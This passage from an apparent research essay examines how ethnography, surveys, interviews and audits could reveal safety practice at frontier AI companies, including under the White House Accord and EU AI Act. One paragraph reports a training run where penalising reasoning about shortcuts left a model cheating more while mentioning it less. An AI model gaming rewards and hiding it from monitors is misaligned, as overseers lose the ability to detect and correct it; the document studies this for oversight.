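The company's files would show a request for a week and a delay of four days, which looks like a reasonable compromise. The three-week option disappeared before anyone wrote it down. The files would also contain the label "test environment issue" but no record of the few minutes in which people settled on it. Vaughan could trace NASA's reclassified anomalies only because engineers had written down their reasoning at the time.

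The altered test is a workaround, a small change that gets people past a rule or obstacle without openly challenging it. The change might appear in the logs, but someone would have to think to compare the instructions for the two runs to notice it. An observer at the next desk could ask the tester why she was adding a sentence.

Several people probably said nothing on Tuesday, and most of them may have had nothing to say, so an observer would know that the tester was holding something back only if she had mentioned her check beforehand or explained herself afterwards. Lamont and Swidler are right that an observer also has to ask questions, but this observer would know whom to ask and about what.

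None of this proves that the model was dangerous or that anybody behaved badly. The second test may be more realistic if customers will also get the model with the added instruction.

### What the other sources do better

Companies sometimes publish accounts of their own failures. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to a model's written reasoning during training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable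 run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

An ethnographer could not have discovered this by watching the engineers, because that required measurements across a large number of the model's answers. Fieldwork could show who noticed the mistake, how long that took, and whether anyone had warned of it.

Documents also let researchers compare many companies at once. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition with a C+, and that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Anyone can check whether a company has weakened its commitments by comparing this year's policy with last year's.

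But the companies decide much of what the graders see. For the December 2025 edition, reviewers used public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies (Fortune, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's (2025) questionnaire let companies skip the whole section on whistleblowing by choosing "prefer not to answer", and the Chinese company Z.ai did so. A company can also decide that a model does not need a safety report. OpenAI did not publish one for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because, Fortune reported, it considered the model "not a frontier model".

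Anonymous surveys can reach people who would never speak in front of an observer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take one. It promises not to compare or rank the companies, so nobody can hurt or help an employer by answering. That probably makes their answers franker, but it also means a regulator can't use the results to find the company with the worst problems.

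Surveys can also show how common something is. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study in which 82% of AI workers said they kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. An observer could not establish such a figure. If it holds for frontier companies, the silent tester in the example is typical, but whether it holds depends on who the study counted as an AI worker. The figure also does not show how serious the concerns were or whether people raised them privately after the meeting.

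A survey result can be far from the true figure when many people don't answer. Suppose a company has 300 safety staff, 120 reply to a survey, and 36 of them (30%) say they have held back a concern. The true share among all staff could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 180 have done so, to 72%, if all of them have. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

It also matters whether a survey asks about conduct or opinions. In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what companies building highly capable AI should do, and 51 experts replied. Their answers are useful for deciding what good practice would be, but provide little evidence about whether any company follows it.

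Interviews can cover several companies quickly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who feared that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. An observer would have needed months and permission from both companies to learn as much about the mood there. Some employees also voice such fears publicly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that after the researcher resigned in September 2026, key staff still at Anthropic endorsed the view that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

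People can more easily give an accurate report of a general fear than of a meeting. Lamont and Swidler defend interviews but warn that people recounting events in hindsight give them a direction they did not have at the time. The people at Tuesday's meeting will probably remember the six runs as a glitch if the model in the example causes no trouble, but some will remember having been worried all along if it does serious damage.

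### How many meetings an observer needs to see

Suppose that a practice, such as relabelling a warning without new evidence, occurs in 5% of a company's safety meetings, independently of what happens in other meetings. An observer of 20 meetings has a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of seeing it at least once. With 60 meetings, the probability is about 95%. If the practice occurs in only 1% of meetings, the observer has an 18% chance of seeing it in 20 meetings and needs to attend about 300 to reach 95%.

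An observer who attends 20 meetings and never sees a practice has not shown that it is rare. At the usual 95% confidence level, the observer can rule out only rates above about 14% of meetings. Seeing the practice once in 20 meetings proves that it exists, but the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

The calculation also assumes that the observer recognises the practice every time it occurs. Someone who notices it only half the time has about a 40% chance of catching it at least once in 20 meetings, rather than 64%.

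Real meetings are not independent either. The overall rate could be 5% because one team in twenty relabels warnings at every meeting and the others never do. An observer who joins one team at random then has a 5% chance of seeing the relabeling, even after a year. Spending a few weeks with each of several teams would be better, although people may not get used to the observer that quickly. An observer could also attend mainly the meetings just before launches, when trouble seems most likely. That improves the chance of seeing the practice, but the observer can no longer say how common it is in ordinary weeks.

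### Reactivity, private channels and checking

People who know that a researcher is taking notes may ask more careful questions than usual or put off awkward topics. This reactivity usually makes bad practice look rarer than it is, so seeing bad practice is stronger evidence than not seeing it. People still make mistakes while being watched, as pilots often did in front of cockpit observers.

Jerolmack and Khan give one example of how reactivity can fade. When Sudhir Venkatesh began fieldwork in a public housing project, gang members and community organisers performed for him. Over time they came to see his research as a hustle like their own, and traded information, which he later verified, for services he might provide. They also let him watch them negotiate with each other and with the police, when too much was at stake for them to perform for a visitor. The example supports the usual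 advice to stay a long time, and suggests that a tense launch meeting may be more revealing than a calm weekly one. But the evidence is Venkatesh's own account of his success. He also won people's trust partly by being useful to them, which is a common way for observers to lose their independence.

A company's own records could provide a rough test of whether an observer changes people's behavior. If meeting minutes show twice as many objections in the month after the observer arrives as in the month before, and the number then falls back, people were probably behaving differently at first. The test is imperfect because whoever takes the minutes also knows about the observer.

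Spending longer at a lab does not help an observer see what people say in private channels. For example, an observer might reasonably write that a Tuesday meeting set a release date, when two people made it final by private message that evening. If the observer gains access to such messages, people may start telephoning instead.

Lamont and Swidler also raise the problem of relying on one site. Jay MacLeod's study compared two groups of young men in a single housing project, and they ask what he would have concluded if he had met different ones. Similarly, an observer who spends a year with a careful biology team might write a reassuring account of a company whose cybersecurity team is cutting corners. With only one observer, nobody can tell how much of the account reflects that person's temperament or friendships.

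Outsiders have trouble checking ethnographic accounts because researchers usually keep their field notes private and give the people in them false names. A second researcher also could not simply walk into an AI company and ask the same people what had happened. Surveys are easier to repeat, and interviewers can keep recordings. Steven Lubet, a law professor who had disputed parts of Goffman's work in Philadelphia, criticised common ethnographic practices in a 2017 book and suggested how to make them more rigorous. He wrote in Social Science Space (2021) that a review article co-written by Jerolmack spent almost an entire section responding to him.

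### Choosing a method

Researchers can start with public documents to learn what a company has promised, whether it has changed the promise, and how its models performed in the tests it chose to report. An anonymous survey is best for finding out how many people have held back a concern or felt pressure to approve a launch, if enough people respond. Interviews are well suited to learning what people believe and fear, how they explain their choices, and what happened at events no researcher attended. They work better within days of a decision than after everyone knows how it turned out.

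Observation is worth the effort when researchers want to know how a team reaches a decision, including which options people drop, what turns a warning into a routine problem, who keeps quiet, and how people get around a rule without breaking it. It is also the best way to find out whether decoupling is happening in a particular team.

The order in which researchers use these methods also matters. A survey might show that staff hold back most often in the final review before a launch, and an observer could then attend those reviews and interview people the next day. If the observer saw a tester get a worrying result, add a helpful instruction and then get a clean result, researchers could use a second survey to ask testers throughout the industry whether they had ever done the same.

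## How field findings could inform audits of AI companies

A scholar who has watched a safety team for a year can explain how it reaches decisions. A regulator or board of directors usually wants to know only whether a particular company does what it says. That calls for an audit, in which someone with a duty to report examines an organisation's claims or conduct against stated criteria. Yung-Hsuan Wu, then a master's student in Geneva, made what is probably the most direct proposal for using fieldwork in AI audits.

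### Three months in a foundation's AI lab

From October to December 2023, Wu studied the AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats from small and developing states. He visited the lab in Belgrade twice and joined other meetings online. The developers were building a system to report on international conferences. It transcribed and summarised session recordings and answered questions through a chatbot. Wu recorded meetings with people's consent, read some of the code, and in his notes kept what he had seen separate from his interpretations.

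He describes three vignettes. The first concerns the foundation's director, who had wanted a system like this long before anyone could build it. In 1992 he had written a thesis on a program that would assign legal responsibility for international environmental accidents. The director told the lab to automate the whole reporting process rather than build a separate tool for transcripts or summaries. The developers therefore had to describe reporting as a fixed series of steps, which left out things a human reporter might do on the spot, such as emailing a speaker to clarify a remark.

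In the second vignette, the developers had to decide what a summary should contain. They consulted a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided the answers into key points and supporting facts. The system then produced summaries in that form. The foundation's lead reporter had covered one of the conferences for years and mainly wanted to know what speakers were saying for the first time, so the lab began working on that too. Wu also influenced the design by drawing flowcharts of a typical panel discussion, based on his experience of a handful of conferences, and writing a script that prompted a model to extract information accordingly.

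The third vignette is about the chatbot, which searched for passages close in meaning to the user's question but ignored their context. The lab's manager often gave the example of Donald Trump saying that the United States should have a wall on its southern border. The statement was probably official policy if Trump was president at the time, and a personal opinion otherwise. A diplomat who relied on the chatbot could confuse the two. The lab had added a button that displayed the passages behind an answer, and in December it began testing other ways to find passages. The manager called the missing context a performance problem, whereas Wu considers it an ethical one.

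Wu concludes that every design decision about an AI model is both technical and ethical. His vignettes are good evidence that a few people's experience and tastes determined what the system treated as a good summary. But they don't fully support his general conclusion, since many design decisions barely affect anyone, and Wu does not report that the chatbot misled any user.

### A log that an observer keeps

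Software teams already keep audit trails, which are chronological records of changes to a system. Tools such as GitHub create them automatically, and Meta kept a log while training its language model OPT. These records usually show what changed and when, but not what else people considered or who persuaded them. Wu proposes that a social scientist in the lab record this context in a second log, an "ethnographic audit trail". At the foundation, for example, the technical log might contain a new instruction to extract key points and supporting facts, and the observer's log would add that the idea came from a debater.

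Wu contrasts his proposal with an audit at AstraZeneca, a drug company that hired an outsider to check its AI projects against its own ethical principles. The auditor turned the principle of fairness into checkable statements, including one about using "robust, inclusive datasets", and compared them with interviews and company documents. Wu objects that auditors who start from fixed principles may overlook risks the principles don't cover, and that auditors who arrive afterwards can't tell which alternatives the developers rejected. Both objections are reasonable, but Wu's log doesn't include any statements that evidence could contradict, like those AstraZeneca's auditor used. An audit could use the log as evidence, as Wu suggests, but someone would still have to decide which claims to test against it.

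Nobody had tested the method in practice when Wu published it. The foundation was a small non-profit with no competitors to beat to market. It was paying Wu as an intern, although he did the research for his university and describes it as academically independent. He could not keep copies of most of the technical material, so others can't check his account against it. He also accepts that no observer can explain every small change, and that it takes experience to know which ones matter.

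He gained access more easily because he could write a little code. He describes a "skill-to-access" ratio, in which people who could help with harder tasks earned more trust and saw more of the system. In a frontier AI company, this would favour observers who are nearly engineers themselves and who may share the engineers' idea of what counts as a normal result.

Wu also hopes that embedded ethnographers would present their findings to developers regularly and so encourage them to think about ethics. That could well improve the product, but an observer who has advised a team is poorly placed to audit it, for the reasons that came up with Meta's election studies. (Wu later became an auditor of algorithms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Yung-Hsuan Wu*.)

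### What auditors of AI companies now have to examine

Six large AI companies are about to get outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing, and a committee of independent directors to receive all the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism.

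In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditor's task also became less clear. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls worked, which could include watching whether staff followed them. But the White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes an internal team and an auditor who will "monitor model safety". A company might think it had met the commitment by paying someone to test its models.

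Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may do the audits or what independence requires. A firm could therefore accept a very narrow task, or give a favourable opinion of controls it had helped to design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, calls for rules partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that would probably gain from strict rules, but they are right that such rules are missing.

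The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against companies that make general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model (if necessary by examining the source code), restrict its sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

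That chapter contains a measure on "healthy risk culture", which is closer to what fieldwork studies than anything in the Act itself. Its signs of a healthy culture include staff who can challenge decisions about serious risks, reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys are useful, but the company normally runs them, and they measure comfort more directly than what happens to a concern once it is raised.

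The US Congress has only draft bills. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would make third-party audits compulsory and protect whistleblowers (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). Transformer reported in December that a later draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The most detailed proposal is a research paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors can see and how confident they can be. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system. At the second, they spend months or longer and also examine how the company works.

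| Rule or proposal | Models and documents | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Controls on a model's abilities and behaviour | Only if the auditor chooses to check whether staff follow the controls |
| EU AI Act | Company documents and tests of the model | Indirectly, through demands for information |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model | Signs of a healthy risk culture, mostly from the company's own evidence |
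| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluations by officials inside the company | Possible, if officials can attend meetings about releases |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, first level | Outside access to several versions of a model, and some private information | Limited information about decisions on that model |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, second level | Partial access to the model's inner workings, test logs and full safety arguments | Interviews with staff in several departments, records of management decisions, past incidents |

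Auditors at the second level could learn a lot about conduct without attending meetings. They would see refused requests that someone had written down, and interviewees might tell them about others. They would probably miss requests that people shortened or dropped in conversation. Since these audits would last months anyway, adding a sample of meetings would be a fairly small change.

Auditors also need a way to judge what they find. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises one blueprint for federal rules because some of its requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. Methods for judging conduct are probably even less developed than methods for judging models. Auditors can use existing tests of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they have no standard test of whether managers listen to the people who run those tests.

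### Testing one claim

If a company says its safety team can delay a launch, an auditor first has to restate this as a claim that evidence could disprove. For example, the claim could be that when the team asks for more time because of an unexplained test result, the company will not release the model until the team is satisfied or a named senior executive overrules the team in writing, with reasons.

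It would then count against the claim if the company released a model while a request was still open, if it overruled the team without giving reasons, or if the team cut its request short because somebody had said the date could not move. The auditor should agree on these criteria with the company before seeing any evidence, because afterwards both sides will be tempted to adjust them.

The auditor also has to decide which launches to watch. If the company plans twelve in a year, the auditor could pick six at random and follow each for its last three weeks, attending the safety team's meetings as well as the formal reviews. The company should not choose the six. If it ignored one request that year, an auditor who watched half the launches would have only a 50% chance of being there, so the auditor should also examine the records of the other six. Some ordinary meetings are also worth attending,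 though an auditor who attends a few dozen can easily miss a rare practice.

The next step is to divide the notes into episodes. An episode could begin when someone first gives a reason to wait and end when the launch date is final. Two people then code every episode separately, using written definitions of terms such as "new evidence". They could practise on 40 episodes from old records. Suppose each coder decides that the team dropped its request without new evidence in ten of the 40 episodes, and their answers match for 34 of the 40.

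The two coders agreed on 85% of the episodes, but two people who each applied the label to a random quarter of the episodes would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6 here. Many researchers would call this moderate agreement. The coders should discuss the six disagreements and improve their definitions before they judge a real company.

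The auditor then compares the episodes with records, such as the history of the launch date, the test logs and messages between managers. Internal messages are often much more informative than policies. Duball relays a New York Times report, partly based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the emails, executives also called for faster testing. A journalist could learn this from written evidence, without observing anyone. An observer is most useful for finding out what people did not write down, and can also tell the auditor which records to request.

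Staff should be able to respond before the auditor reaches a conclusion. The people involved in an episode could read the auditor's description without their managers present and have two weeks to correct facts or add an explanation. They might explain, for example, that the team shortened its request because a colleague had found a quicker test. If the auditor is not convinced, the report should include the disagreement. Nobody at the company should be able to delete an episode, although the auditor should remove details that could help someone build a weapon.

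In this invented example, the auditor finds nine requests for more time.

| What happened to the request | Number | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The company agreed, and the launch moved because of it | 2 | Supports it |
| The company agreed, but the launch was already late for another reason | 2 | None |
| The team withdrew it after a new test explained the result | 1 | None |
| The named executive refused it and gave written reasons | 1 | Consistent with it |
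| The team shortened it because somebody said the date could not move | 2 | Counts against it |
| The company released the model while it was still open | 1 | Counts against it |

A press officer could truthfully say that the company had agreed to four requests and formally refused only one. The auditor would conclude that the team can sometimes delay a launch, but not reliably, and might grade the claim "partly supported". An auditor using a stricter definition would count the executive's refusal against the claim, because if someone can overrule the team, the team can only make that person explain the decision.

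The auditor should separately rate the evidence behind the grade. An episode that the observer saw and the records confirm deserves more weight than one that a single interviewee remembers. If the auditor finds no requests, the grade should be "not tested". The company may have had an uneventful year, or its staff may have learned that asking is pointless, and the auditor would need interviews to find out which.

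### What the observer may tell the auditor

An auditor can follow this procedure only if people speak fairly freely in front of the observer. Ethnographers usually encourage this by promising not to reveal who said what. But auditors have a duty to report, and if they leave out a serious finding to protect someone, their audit opinion misleads everyone who relies on it.

A tester might tell the observer in private that she changed a test's instructions to get a clean result. If the observer keeps quiet, the company may release a dangerous model. But if the observer reports it, the tester may lose her job, and nobody on the team will confide in an observer again.

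Courts may also demand information that an observer has promised to keep secret. In 1993 an American judge jailed the sociologist Rik Scarce for 159 days because he would not tell a grand jury about confidential conversations with animal rights activists he was studying. Few researchers would go to jail to protect a company's employees, and it is unfair to promise those employees confidentiality that the researcher can't maintain.

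One solution is to separate the roles of researcher and auditor. A researcher studies the team under a promise of confidentiality and publishes general findings, such as that testers sometimes change the instructions between two runs. An auditor who has read this can compare the instructions for every repeated test without learning who spoke to the researcher. The auditor tells staff from the start that anything they say may appear in the audit report. This protects informants well, but it is slow, because the researcher may know about a dangerous model months before an auditor thinks to look for the problem.

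The observer can share aggregated findings sooner. The observer could tell the auditor that staff shortened two of nine requests but not identify the two, much as airlines leave crews' names out of cockpit audits. But with only six observed launches, the company could probably work out who was involved. Combining figures from several companies would protect people's identities better, but it would also hide which company had the problem.

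The third possibility is to agree in advance on a threshold for disclosure. The consent form could say that the observer will keep confidences unless they learn of an imminent risk of serious harm, a false statement to a regulator, or the destruction of evidence. People then know the terms before they speak, but they will be most careful about those subjects. A vague threshold such as "serious safety concerns" could also cover almost anything a safety team discusses.

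The observer can reduce the harm by reporting the problem without naming the tester. A recommendation such as "Repeat this test with the original instructions before release" gives the auditor enough to act on. The observer should also tell the tester first, so that she has the chance to report the problem herself. California's whistleblower law might then protect her. It probably wouldn't protect the observer, who is not an employee of the company, so the access agreement should give the observer similar protection.

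For a frontier AI company, the best combination seems to be separate roles for the auditor and the researcher, with a narrow threshold for breaking confidentiality. An auditor with good access to records and meetings can be thorough without confidential testimony, but a long study of why people keep quiet depends on it. The researcher would rarely have to break a confidence, but would have a clear duty to do so if lives were at stake. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants avoid the conflict between confidentiality and reporting because everyone knows they work for the regulator, but they probably hear fewer confessions for the same reason.

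### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gave a reason to doubt that any of this would work. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) examines how audits spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. Auditors can't check everything an organisation does, so they tend to check its system for checking itself, which Power calls the "control of control". The organisation responds by producing the forms, committees and records that auditors look for.

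Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. The organisation may keep the audit paperwork separate from its real work, which is decoupling again. Or the audit may change the work itself, so that people spend their time on whatever auditors can measure. In both cases, outsiders feel reassured and can't easily tell whether the audit achieved anything. When a scandal shows that it didn't, people usually demand more audits.

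The White House Accord fits this description fairly well. Only the first of its four layers deals directly with the models. The other three, the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee, check whether someone else is doing the checking.

Sending in an observer does not stop a company from performing for the audit. A company that knows auditors count delays could set every internal launch date a week early, then give the safety team the week it asks for. The auditor would record each of these as a real delay, even though the company launched when it had always intended to. Staff could also hold the real discussion the evening before a meeting and repeat a polite version in front of the observer. After a few years, producing well-documented requests for delays might become someone's main job on the safety team.

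Power still thought organisations should be checked. In his 1994 pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, he contrasted distant, numerical, after-the-fact auditing with a style he preferred, which would be local, qualitative and closer to the work as it happens. Fieldwork has much in common with this second style. It loses some of that advantage when an auditor reduces it to nine coded episodes and a grade, so the report should include a description of each episode as well as the count. A reader might then notice a pattern that the count omits, such as every delay lasting exactly a week.

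The best answer to Power, however, is an experiment which suggests that audits become rituals partly because of how people set them up. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors they were required to hire to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly gave some plants a different system. Their auditors were randomly assigned, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone else would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

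A public body could similarly assign auditors to AI companies and pay them from a fund to which all the companies contribute. A second team could recode some episodes from the original notes, or turn up at a launch that the first team had not planned to watch. Regulators could keep the grades and compare them with later incidents. If companies with good grades ignored just as many warnings as the others, it would be clear that the audits were a ritual.

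The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect because a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but a launch meeting can't be repeated for a second observer. Checks on an observer's judgment will therefore always be looser than checks on a pollution reading. But the incentives are much the same, and under the White House Accord the six companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat used to do.
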